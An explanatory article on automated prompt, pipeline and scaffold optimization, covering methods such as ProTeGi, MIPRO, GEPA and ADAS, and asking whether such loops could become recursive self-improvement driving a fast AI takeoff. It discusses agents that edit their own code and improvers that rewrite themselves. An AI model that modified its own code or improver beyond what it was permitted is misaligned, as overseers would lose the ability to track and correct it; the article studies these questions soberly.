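# Automated prompt and scaffold optimization as a self-improvement loop

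## What the loop is and why it bears on fast takeoff

In automated prompt and scaffold optimization, a language model searches for better instructions and surrounding software for a language model whose trained parameters stay fixed. Engineers have long done this work by hand, reading through failed attempts, rewording an instruction or adding a tool, and rerunning the tests. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly had models do more of this work.

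The practice matters outside engineering because it is a working form of AI self-improvement. According to an old argument, an AI that can improve itself could go from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability within days or months. Writers on AI risk call this a fast takeoff. People can test part of the argument by measuring the results of loops that rewrite prompts and code.

### One bug, one model, one scaffold

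Suppose an online shop charges the wrong total whenever a customer enters a discount code. Somebody has to find the faulty line among hundreds of files and fix it without breaking anything else.

A base model is the trained language model alone, which takes in text and produces text. Its weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it responds. It may well be able to recognize a discount bug, but it can't open a file or run a test by itself. The scaffold is everything around the model that lets it do these things. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. For the shop, the prompt is the standing instruction that the model reads at the start of every job. The tools open files and run tests, the memory holds notes from earlier jobs, and the control logic determines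 when to call the model again and when to stop. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness".

A pipeline is a program that makes several model calls, each with its own prompt. One call might guess which file contains a bug, another might write a fix, and a third might review it. In *GEPA*, a paper on a prompt-search method of the same name, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe such a system as a set of modules, each with a prompt and weights, plus the control flow that runs them. This description makes it easy to see which parts a given search can change. GEPA rewrites the prompts and leaves the weights unchanged.

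Ren and colleagues reserve "self-improvement" for changes that outlast the task. An agent working on the discount bug might discover that the tests need a running database, but if it loses that fact when the job ends, the discovery doesn't count as self-improvement.

### The loop in four steps

Methods differ a good deal in their details, but nearly all of them repeat the same round:

1. Propose a change. A model or agent, the proposer, reads the current scaffold and usually some record of past failures, then writes an edit. It might add the instruction "run the failing test before you touch any file".
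2. Run the changed scaffold on tasks. The same base model now works through a list of bugs under the new instruction. One complete attempt at one bug is a rollout.
3. Score the attempts. An evaluator, here the shop's test suite, marks each repair as passing or failing. For tasks without tests, another model may act as judge.
4. Keep the change or reject it, and start again.

The weights, tasks and evaluator stay fixed within a round, so any change in the score comes from the edit or from chance. A model can fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. In most systems, the proposer and the rule for keeping changes also stay the same across rounds.

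Systems handle the fourth step differently. GEPA first tries a new prompt on a small batch of tasks. If the new prompt scores higher than the old one, it joins a pool of candidates and is tested on a larger validation set. The system in *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) stores every working candidate's code, scores and logs in a folder that the proposer can search, and picks winners only at the end. A failed edit still has some use, because the proposer can read why it failed.

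In what is called "self-improvement", one AI system is often improving another. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the proposer was Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and it revised the scaffold of GPT-OSS-120B, another company's model. Whether the proposer and the target are the same system matters little for the score, but it matters a lot for whether the loop is recursive.

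### The search as an optimization problem

Agrawal and colleagues and Lee and colleagues write down nearly the same objective. With the weights fixed and a limit on effort, it comes to this:

$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,r(M,s,x)\,\big]\qquad\text{using at most } B \text{ rollouts}$$

Here $M$ is the base model, $s$ is a scaffold, and $x$ is a task from some population of tasks $\mathcal{T}$, such as all the bugs the shop is likely to encounter. The reward $r(M,s,x)$ is the model's score on task $x$ when it runs in scaffold $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks and over the randomness in the model's output. The search looks for the scaffold $s^{*}$ with the highest average reward, without changing $M$.

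Nobody can compute that average because nobody has all the bugs, so the search uses the average over a finite list instead. A scaffold can score well by fitting the quirks of that list. Careful researchers therefore test the final scaffold on tasks held out from the search.

The budget $B$ tightly limits how many candidates a search can try. With 50 bugs on the list and 2,000 rollouts to spend, a search that tries every candidate once on every bug can test 40 scaffolds, with no rollouts left for repeat runs to average out luck. A typical Meta-Harness run evaluates about 60. The space of possible prompts and programs is practically endless, so a method that tries a few dozen of them depends almost entirely on how good its guesses are.

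These methods use a language model to propose changes because a scaffold is text or code. Networks are usually trained by adjusting each weight in the direction that raises the score, which has no direct equivalent for a paragraph of instructions. A language model can instead read the log of a failed repair, notice that the agent edited the wrong file, and suggest a remedy. Agrawal and colleagues rely heavily on this ability, arguing that a log with its error messages offers far more to learn from than the final score alone.

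### How much a scaffold can matter

Optimizing $s$ is worthwhile only if changing it can improve the score while $M$ stays fixed. It can, sometimes by a lot. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% under one harness and 99.9% under another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player must work out.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran both harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that play can continue. The two headline scores come from different settings for how long the model thinks, but that hardly affects the comparison. At the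 maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The 99.9% run with the Provider Adapter cost roughly $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run with the Standard harness.

ARC Prize does not present either harness as the product of automated search. The useful settings seem to have come from an earlier investigation by people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how the company's staff looked into the poor results of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They read the game logs and saw that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they switched on retained reasoning and compaction, the score on the public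 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. In the automated loop, a model does what the staff did here: it reads the failures, proposes a change and runs the test again.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in favoring the harness that gives its models higher scores, and ARC Prize still treats the Standard harness as the fair basis for comparing companies. But the size of the effect is hard to dispute, and the effect also appears on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long computing tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 75.3% on it, depending on which human-written scaffold it used. These scores come from the public leaderboard and exclude one higher entry that Lee and colleagues could not reproduce.

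A good part of the ARC-AGI-3 jump seems to have come from fixing one problem, which was that the model kept losing track of its earlier reasoning. Engineers can make that fix only once. Large differences between scaffolds show that a bad scaffold wastes a lot of a model's ability, but they don't show how much more ability engineers can keep adding by improving a good one.

### What the loop can edit, and when it becomes recursive

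The narrowest target is a prompt. For the shop, a search might turn "fix the bug" into a page of advice about reproducing the failure, reading the logs and leaving unrelated files alone. A search over pipelines can change more, since it can add a reviewing call, remove one or change the order of calls. The agent's code is a wider target still, because it defines the agent's tools, manages its memory and runs its control logic. A proposer with access to that code could write a new tool for finding files, or make the agent draft several repairs and submit the best.

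The loop can also edit the improver, meaning the procedure that produces the changes: the proposer, its instructions and its rules for choosing what to build on. This differs in kind from the other targets, and a little notation shows why. Call the improver $I$ and the scaffold after round $t$ $s_t$. When the improver is fixed, every round has the form

$$s_{t+1}=I(s_t)$$

The bug-fixer may get better and better, but $I$ is the same in round 20 as it was in round 1. It has more logs to read by then, so its later proposals may be better informed. Its way of turning logs into proposals has not changed. When the improver can work on itself, the form is

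$$I_{t+1}=I_t(I_t)$$

and the procedure at work in each round is itself a product of the round before. Only here can a gain in one round make the next round's search more skilful, which is why only this kind of editing can make the loop recursive.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) noted that existing prompt optimizers used a model to improve prompts but not to improve the prompt-writer itself. STOP scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces across a set of tasks, then has the improver rewrite its own code to raise that average. They declined to call this full recursive self-improvement because the underlying language model did not change.

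The distinction between editing an agent and editing an improver is less sharp than the notation suggests. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent fixes bugs and also edits its own code. Because the agent and the proposer are the same program, a better file-editing tool helps it do both. The paper explicitly assumes that a higher score on coding tasks should mean greater skill at self-modification. That is plausible for coding, but *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that it would fail for an agent that writes poetry, because writing better poems doesn't make the agent better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents* also notes that the earlier system relied on a step its agents could not edit, which analyzes past results and writes the instruction for the next self-modification.

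Adding a second improver to improve a fixed one leaves the second one fixed, and adding more levels only repeats the problem. *Hyperagents* avoids this by combining the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into one program that can edit all of its own code. The weights and the evaluator still stay fixed, and in the main experiments so does the rule for choosing which version to build on. Recursion is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how much of its own improver a system can change.

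Recursion also does not guarantee acceleration. The entry on recursive self-improvement at the online forum LessWrong defines the term as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements. That definition is sound, but it does not imply the entry's further claim that each step will yield exponentially more than the last. An improver may find a smaller gain each time it edits itself, or it may make itself worse. Zelikman and colleagues warn that an improver that does better on ordinary tasks need not be better at improving itself.

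### The question

These loops need computing time for the rollouts, but no new chips or training run. Lee and colleagues report that a whole search finishes in a few hours, so at 20 rounds per search, well over a thousand rounds could run in a month. If the gains compounded, with each round improving the improver enough that the next round gained at least as much for the same effort, progress could be very fast on existing hardware. If the gains shrank from round to round, the loop would only reach its ceiling sooner.

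## Searching over prompts and pipelines

Prompts are the easiest part of a scaffold to search over because they are ordinary text, a clumsy edit rarely crashes anything, and the model that follows them can also write new ones. A very simple baseline for prompt search is to have a model write a batch of prompts, test them all and keep the best. A more elaborate method has to beat this baseline before anyone can attribute its gains to each round building on the last.

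### Rewriting a single prompt

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE; Zhou et al., 2022) is close to the simple rival. A model receives a few solved examples, such as five customer emails with their correct labels, and makes many guesses at the instruction that would have led to those answers. APE scores each guess on further examples and keeps the best. An optional second stage rewords the leading instructions without changing their meaning and scores them again. According to *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026), the APE paper reports that this second stage stops improving results within a few rounds, and the software leaves it off by default.

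APE rewords prompts without direction, because the model doesn't learn which earlier prompts did well. In OPRO (Yang and colleagues, 2023), the proposer receives a list of earlier prompts with their scores at every step and writes new ones meant to score higher. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists a configuration in which OPRO starts from an empty prompt and writes 8 new prompts at each of 200 steps, or 1,600 in all. The proposer has to infer from the scores why one wording beats another, and it may never see an example of a mistake.

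Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced ProTeGi, a method that searches for better prompts by using the current prompt's mistakes. It gives the model two fixed instructions: one to identify what is wrong with the prompt, given some wrong answers, and another to correct the prompt, given that criticism. They call the criticism a "gradient", after the numerical slope that ordinary training follows when it adjusts weights. The analogy is loose because the slope is calculated, while the model's criticism may be mistaken.

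### One round on a small task

Suppose the online shop wants to flag every email in which a customer asks for a refund. Staff have labeled 64 messages, and the starting prompt is "Does the customer want a refund? Answer yes or no."

The model runs this prompt on all 64 messages. Twenty of them are real refund requests. The model finds 12, misses 8 and raises 4 false alarms. Pryzant and colleagues score prompts with F1, which counts both kinds of error:

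$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}=\frac{24}{24+4+8}\approx 0.67$$

Here $TP$ is the number of requests found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses.

The search now draws four of the twelve mistakes. In two, the customer wrote something like "I'd like to send these shoes back" and the model answered no. In the other two, the customer asked when an already approved refund would arrive and the model answered yes. Given the prompt and these four messages, the model writes four criticisms. One might be that the prompt doesn't cover returns, and another that it doesn't separate new requests from questions about old ones.

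Each criticism leads to one edited prompt. A good one would be "Answer yes if the customer asks for money back or wants to return an item, even without the word refund. Answer no if the refund has already been approved." The model then rewords each edited prompt twice, so the 4 edited prompts and 8 rewordings make 12 candidates. ProTeGi randomly picks 8 of them to test.

It carries the best four into the next round, so from then on there are four parents and 32 candidates to test. Testing each on 12 messages would take 384 model calls and would leave a rough estimate for every candidate. One of the selection rules that Pryzant and colleagues tried, successive halving, spends the same calls unevenly. It could test all 32 on 4 messages, the better 16 on 8 more, and the best 8 on 16 more. That also comes to 384 calls, but the eight finalists now have 28 results each. Another rule always gives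 the next test to the prompt with the highest value of

$$Q(p)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

where $Q(p)$ is the prompt's average score so far, $N(p)$ the number of tests it has had, $t$ the number of steps taken and $c$ a constant. The second term is large for prompts with few tests, so the rule doesn't drop a prompt after one unlucky result.

If the winning prompt finds 18 of the 20 requests with 3 false alarms, its F1 on these messages is 36/41, or about 0.88. Its F1 on held-out messages would be a fairer measure.

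Pryzant and colleagues ran six such steps with a January 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo on four classification tasks: hate speech, false political statements, Arabic sarcasm, and attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. ProTeGi improved on the starting prompt by 15.3% on average and 31% in the best case. It beat undirected APE-style rewording by 3.9% on average. These figures use the best test score among the final prompts, which inflates them somewhat.

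To test how much iteration adds beyond sampling, they compared the full method on three of the tasks with a version that generated candidates without iterating. The full method had F1 scores of 0.85, 0.67 and 0.88, compared with 0.80, 0.63 and 0.87 without iteration, so building on earlier winners added 1 to 5 points. A greedy version, which kept only one candidate per round, did no better than the version without iteration on one task and worse on another.

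The two instructions ProTeGi uses never change. Promptbreeder, by Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also searches over instructions of this kind. It keeps a population of task prompts, each paired with a mutation prompt, an instruction for changing the task prompt. A mutation prompt might be "rewrite this instruction so that a child could follow it". Promptbreeder compares two members of the population on a batch of tasks and replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. In some rounds, the model also rewrites the mutation prompt. Because mutation prompts are copied along with their task prompts, those that tend to produce good task prompts spread through the population.

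Promptbreeder is partly recursive because it rewrites its own mutation prompts. However, people wrote the instructions for that rewriting, and the rule for choosing winners does not change.

### Several prompts and one score

In a pipeline, unlike a single prompt, a mistake in one call can carry through to the final answer. For example, a program might answer questions from Wikipedia using four calls. The first searches for an article, the second summarizes it, the third uses the summary to write another search, and the fourth writes the answer. Someone asks for the population of a whole region, and the first search returns an article about one small parish in it. The second search repeats the original question and finds nothing new, so the final answer gives the population of the parish.

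This attempt scores zero, but the score doesn't show which prompt to fix. The fault was in the second search, and the last call did reasonable work with the material it had. A prompt optimizer could still waste hundreds of rollouts rewording the answer prompt. In a neural network, backpropagation solves this credit problem by calculating how much each weight contributed to the error, but as the survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) points out, that calculation doesn't work across the separate parts of a pipeline.

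DSPy, a programming framework that Khattab and colleagues published in 2023, lets developers write a language-model program as a set of modules and leave the wording of the prompts to an optimizer. Its best-known optimizer is MIPRO (Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2024), which tries combinations of prompts and keeps statistics on the results to estimate how much each prompt contributes.

The optimizer begins by running the program on training tasks and saving the successful attempts. The inputs and outputs of each module in those attempts become worked examples that later prompts can include. A model also writes several alternative instructions for each module. The heaviest setting of the current version, MIPROv2, has 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples for each module. This gives 324 possible pairings for a program with one module, about 105,000 combinations for two modules and about 11 billion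 for four.

There are too many combinations to test them all, so MIPRO builds a statistical model of the scores. It tests some combinations on small batches of tasks, notes which choices appear more often in the good results than in the bad ones, and favors those choices in the next combinations. For example, if one instruction for the second search keeps appearing in high-scoring programs, MIPRO favors it even though nobody has examined what it did. MIPRO has to search over instructions and examples together, because an instruction that works well alone may add nothing beside examples that already show the same thing.

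TextGrad, by Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2024), assigns credit by working backwards through the pipeline, as backpropagation does, but with a model's written criticism at each step in place of a derivative. First, a model criticizes the final answer, for example for giving the population of the parish when the question was about the region. TextGrad then gives a model that criticism, along with the answering step's input and output, and asks what the input should have contained. The reply, that the material lacked any article on the region, becomes the criticism of the step before. By the second search, the criticism is in effect that the query should have been better, and a model edits that module's prompt accordingly.

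*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi et al., 2025) trains a local reward function for each component of a pipeline, designed so that a higher local score goes with a better result for the whole system. The search can then improve one component without running the entire pipeline every time.

### GEPA

GEPA, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, combines written criticism with an evolutionary search. One pass goes like this:

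1. Pick a parent from the pool of candidate programs.
2. Pick one module of that program, taking the modules in turn.
3. Run the program on three training tasks. Save what the module received, how it reasoned and what it wrote, along with the evaluator's comments.
4. Give the proposer this record and the module's current prompt, and ask for a new prompt.
5. Run the new version on the same three tasks. If it beats its parent, score it on the full validation set and add it to the pool.

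The short request in step 4 instructs the model to pick out niche facts about the task and write them into the instruction, because the assistant may not have them later, and to record any general strategy that worked. In a question-answering pipeline, the starting prompt for the second search was a single line asking for a query, given the question and a summary. The prompt that GEPA found fills most of a page. It explains that the missing article often covers a broader subject than the one already found, and gives the example of a question about a wider region when the first search has found only a small parish.

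GEPA depends a good deal on the comments in step 3. On this task, the evaluator has a list of the Wikipedia articles needed and reports which ones are still missing after each stage. This solves much of the credit problem, but people had to write the evaluator and label the articles. With only a record of right and wrong answers, GEPA would have much less information to work with.

Step 1 is the method's most distinctive part. The obvious choice of parent is the candidate with the highest average score, but Agrawal and colleagues found that this tends to trap the search. It finds one decent strategy, tries over and over to refine it, and runs out of budget. GEPA instead keeps every candidate that is best on at least some tasks. Suppose the pool holds four prompts and the validation set has five tasks:

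| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

GEPA removes D because A does at least as well on every task and better on some. The prompts left after such comparisons form a Pareto frontier. A is best or joint best on three tasks, B on two and C on one, so GEPA picks them as parents with probabilities 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. A greedy search would always pick A, so it would never use what let C solve task 5.

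On four benchmarks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping a short list of the top few. The three searches were otherwise identical, including the proposer. The rounds do matter, at least in this setting, since about half of the gain depended on which earlier results the later rounds built on.

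An optional step called Merge combines two candidates that improved different modules, taking the better prompt for each module. It helped GPT-4.1 mini a little, but it cut Qwen3 8B's score on an instruction-following test from 38.6% to 28.2%, well below the starting prompt's score. Chen later saw almost the same drop.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The usual way to improve a model on a task with checkable answers is reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with a standard method of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO has the model attempt one task several times, 12 in these experiments, and compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

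$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\sigma_r$ the spread of rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all 12 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every $A_i$ is zero and the group provides no training signal, but GEPA can still use the logs of the failed attempts to revise the prompt.

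The scores here come from the later version of the paper, which has six benchmarks. They are percentages on held-out tasks for Qwen3 8B. GRPO always had 24,000 rollouts.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | Obeying exact constraints on the output | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
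| HoVer | Finding the articles needed to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Using an outside model without leaking private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA won on five of the six benchmarks, by about 6 points on average. The paper's first version had only the four non-mathematics benchmarks, where the average lead is about 10 points, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of benchmarks. GEPA's big wins were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where a page of search advice fixes a recurring mistake. On AIME-2025, where the model is given the full problem and has to reason well, training the weights did better by 6 points. The test has only 30 questions, which the model attempted five times each,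 so that gap amounts to fewer than two questions.

The paper's best-known claim is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Anyone running the search has to run the whole budget, because they can't know in advance when the best prompt will turn up. Counted that way, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts. Most of its rollouts went into validation, and it needed between 79 and 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts.

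GRPO may not have had a fair chance. In 24,000 rollouts it gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, which suggests that training had barely started rather than reached its limit. Agrawal and colleagues write that reinforcement learning projects often use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They tuned GRPO's settings by hand and, for these six results, trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. When they trained the whole model on a version of HoVer, the gap between the two methods was similar. The comparison is good evidence that reading logs improves results more than reinforcement learning does when given a few thousand attempts, but it doesn't show which method would score higher with an unlimited budget.

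In the same paper, GEPA clearly outperformed the other prompt optimizers. It raised the average score on GPT-4.1 mini from 53.0% to 65.2%, while TextGrad reached 59.1% and MIPROv2 58.7% with similar budgets. The prompts it found for Qwen3 8B reached 62.0% on GPT-4.1 mini without any changes, which suggests that they contain advice about the tasks and not just wordings that suit one model.

### Playbooks of lessons

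GEPA rewrites a module's whole prompt at each step, and a rewrite can lose advice that took many rollouts to learn. Agentic Context Engineering, a method from 2025, tries to avoid this loss by growing a playbook of short, separate lessons. It uses language models in three roles. A generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt. A reflector reads the log of the attempt and works out what helped and what went wrong. A curator turns these findings into a few new entries, such as "this payment service returns 20 results per page, so keep asking until a page comes back empty".

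Ordinary code then adds the entries without changing the rest of the playbook. Each entry carries a count of how often it helped or did harm, which later rounds can use to decide whether to correct or drop it, and the system merges entries that repeat each other. A playbook can keep accumulating knowledge as long as new tasks bring new lessons and the prompt has room for them. The reflector's and curator's instructions stay fixed, so the process that updates the playbook doesn't change.

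A related optimizer, SkillOpt, edits a single document of advice that the model reads before each task. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri et al., 2026) describes how a second model reads successful and failed attempts and may add, delete or replace only a limited number of passages per step. SkillOpt accepts an edit only if it beats the best score so far on a separate set of tasks. It stores rejected edits to make the second model less likely to propose them again.

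### What reflection adds to sampling

The methods that use written criticism all assume that the model can tell why an attempt failed. Ma and colleagues tested this assumption in 2024, using GPT-4 to propose prompts and two weaker models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat, to do the tasks. They gave five methods the same starting prompts and search procedure, so the methods differed only in how they wrote new prompts. On four reasoning and language tasks, APE's undirected rewording often did about as well as the methods that analyze errors, and it generally beat OPRO. Two elaborate kinds of reflection did not clearly improve on the simple kind.

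They then gave the proposer, GPT-4, false errors to explain. They altered the recorded answers of Llama-2-70B-chat, drew "mistakes" from the altered record, and had GPT-4 explain what was wrong with the prompt. On three of the four tasks, the search went about as well as with real mistakes. On the fourth it did slightly worse, though the best scores were close. GPT-4 was apparently giving much the same advice regardless of the errors it was shown, based on its prior knowledge of such tasks.

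That result is partly dated, because GPT-4 is several generations old. The errors in these tests were also short answers to short questions, which offer much less to diagnose than a log that shows a search returning the wrong article. But the false-error test is a good one, and a high final score can't replace it, because a search can improve a prompt with generic advice and a good evaluator even if the diagnosis is worthless.

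Chen tested the same suspicion more recently. His control method gives a model some randomly chosen examples, has it write a prompt, scores the prompt, keeps it if it beats the best so far, and repeats. The model is never given a log, a mistake or an earlier prompt. On GPT-4.1 mini and the six benchmarks that GEPA used, the control and GEPA both averaged about 61%, but the control needed only 1,761 rollouts on average, compared with 3,936 for GEPA.

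The tie hides differences between tasks. The control did better on instruction following and privacy. It also did better on HoVer, but only after Chen raised its budget to about 7,000 rollouts. GEPA did better on LiveBench-Math and on HotpotQA, where it led by 6 points. The result for GPT-4.1 mini rests on a single run, so the individual differences are uncertain, but the pattern makes sense. A capable model can write a good prompt from a few examples when the task is to obey stated rules, but if a pipeline keeps failing at one step, it helps to look at that step.

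A search without memory has diminishing returns. If the quality of its prompts follows a bell curve, the best of 10 draws lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Each tenfold increase in draws adds less than the one before. So where GEPA only matches the control, its gains are no larger than those of a search that must slow down as it continues.

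Chen's other experiment bears even more directly on compounding because its improver learns, but the learning added at most a few points. StablePrompt, a method by Kwon and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts, so that it should write better ones as the search goes on. Chen froze that model's weights and left everything else in place. On two groups of classification tasks, the frozen version scored within half a point of the trained one. Training added 1.8 points on a large set of exam questions and 2.3 points on open-ended generation. On tasks where the model had to find the instruction behind some examples, training added 4.4 points at equal effort, but the frozen version caught up when Chen let it run about three times as long. The model was small and old, with 7 billion weights.

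### When the search fails to beat the starting prompt

Some searches don't improve on the starting prompt. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) tested an optimizer that revises prompts based on their errors, modeled on PE2, a 2024 method. They used GPT-4o-mini both to do the tasks and to revise the prompts, and ran the search with 100, 200 and 300 examples on six datasets covering arithmetic, logic, common sense and facts. The optimized prompts averaged 74.1%, 74.3% and 74.0%, compared with 74.5% for the plain starting prompt. Putting the examples directly into the prompt worked better, averaging up to 77.8%, and showing the model the five most similar examples for each question reached 78.3%.

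The search in that study ran for only three iterations, and the model revising the prompts was small and dated. Each dataset had 200 test questions, so the margin of error on any one score is several points. The study is weak evidence against prompt optimization in general, but it shows that a short search with such a model can fail even when it has plenty of examples.

Giummarra and colleagues used the official GEPA and SkillOpt software on two much newer open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, both of which reason before they answer. On competition-style mathematics problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek's score from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. Much of DeepSeek's gain came from giving complete answers in a form that the scoring program could read, while Qwen's came from solving more problems correctly. On HotpotQA, GEPA helped neither model. With Qwen, it tried alternative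 prompts and returned the starting one. SkillOpt's one accepted edit for Qwen on HotpotQA raised the score on the tasks used for selection from 0.62 to 0.78 but lowered the held-out score by about 3 points.

When GEPA gained 20 points on HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B in the original experiment, the pipeline had to find its own articles, and GEPA improved how it searched. Giummarra and colleagues instead supplied ten paragraphs that included the answer, so there was no searching to improve.

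That can't be the whole explanation, because Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, also supplied the paragraphs and found large gains. They fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance and ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, with Claude Haiku 4.5 doing the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposing changes to the prompts. The share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%. Their starting prompt had asked for a small data record "and nothing else". The optimized prompts usually kept this instruction but also led the model to reason in writing before it answered.

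This probably explains most of the difference between the two studies, although Han and Kim didn't test the effect of reasoning separately. A model that already reasons before answering has little to gain from a prompt that makes it reason. If that's right, the gain of 20 to 35 points came from a one-time fix, like the harness change on ARC-AGI-3.

The change also left many responses unfinished, a problem only partly visible in the score. Han and Kim limited every answer to 200 tokens, the word-like pieces in which models produce text. Under the optimized prompts, between 14% and 47% of responses hit that limit before they reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the problem disappeared and the scores rose further, to between 55% and 64%. MIPROv2 went from the weakest of the three optimizers to the strongest. Because the ranking changed with the output limit, it is weak evidence of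 which optimizer is better.

Seventeen of Han and Kim's 54 searches failed to raise the score on the test set. Thirteen of these were on IFEval, an instruction-following test where the starting prompt already scored 91%. The other four were MIPROv2 runs in which breaking any formatting rule resulted in a score of zero. Han and Kim also cite a 2026 study by Darshan and Divekar of prompts for models that act as judges. Optimizing these prompts against several criteria at once failed to beat the starting prompt in 6 of 10 configurations.

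Optimization can do harm when the original prompt already scores well. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that answered 97.4% of a set of science questions correctly with its original prompt and a few examples. The optimizer added a clause about the answer format, and the model began to produce answers in the wrong form. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmful edits. One edit combined trivia about honey and the Nile with a strict formatting rule, and it cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The model ended most of its responses with the literal placeholder for the answer instead of a number.

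Gains on one task also don't reliably carry over to another. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyzes individual edits from real searches, using around 20,000 records, each containing a prompt, a question and whether the answer was correct. Optimizers that did well on logical or step-by-step reasoning could substantially lower scores on mathematics or on questions that need several facts.

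Giummarra and colleagues offer a simple way to think about all these failures. They define the headroom of a model on a task as

$$H=s_{\max}-s_{\text{base}}$$

where $s_{\text{base}}$ is the score with the starting prompt and $s_{\max}$ is the best score that any prompt could reach with the same weights. No prompt search can gain more than $H$, however many rounds it runs. Nobody can observe $s_{\max}$ directly, but the choice of starting prompt plainly affects what is left to gain. Giummarra and colleagues began their main experiments from one-line prompts so that the optimizers would have something to improve. In a pilot that began from a prompt they had tuned by hand, neither GEPA nor SkillOpt found anything better.

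## Searching over agent designs with a separate designer

A search over code can change what an agent is able to do, whereas a search over prompts changes the instructions it gets. The proposer can write new tools and rearrange the calls. It could also give the shop's bug-fixer a memory of past repairs, or a check that stops it from submitting a fix before the tests pass. A proposer that writes such programs is in effect designing agents, and in the work covered here it is separate from the agents it designs.

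The extra freedom makes each candidate riskier and more expensive to test. A program can crash on its first task, whereas even a clumsy prompt still runs, and scoring a program fairly takes many long rollouts. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one pass through the 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2 at about $180, even with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The coding agent that redesigned the scaffold cost about $3 for a whole search. Because testing a design costs so much more than proposing one, the designer has to learn as much as it can from every test.

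### Archives and trees

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) described an early system of this kind in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS). They argued that a search over code can in principle reach any agent, because a programming language can express any procedure. To keep the job manageable, they gave the designer a framework of under 100 lines that handled model calls and formatting, so each new agent was a single function.

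Their search starts from an archive of hand-designed agents with their scores. The designer reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent and programs it, then reviews its draft twice to make sure the idea is novel. The new agent attempts validation tasks. If it crashes, the designer can try to repair it up to five times. The agent then joins the archive with its score, and the designer reads the enlarged archive before writing the next agent. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) calls this pattern "sample-evaluate-iterate".

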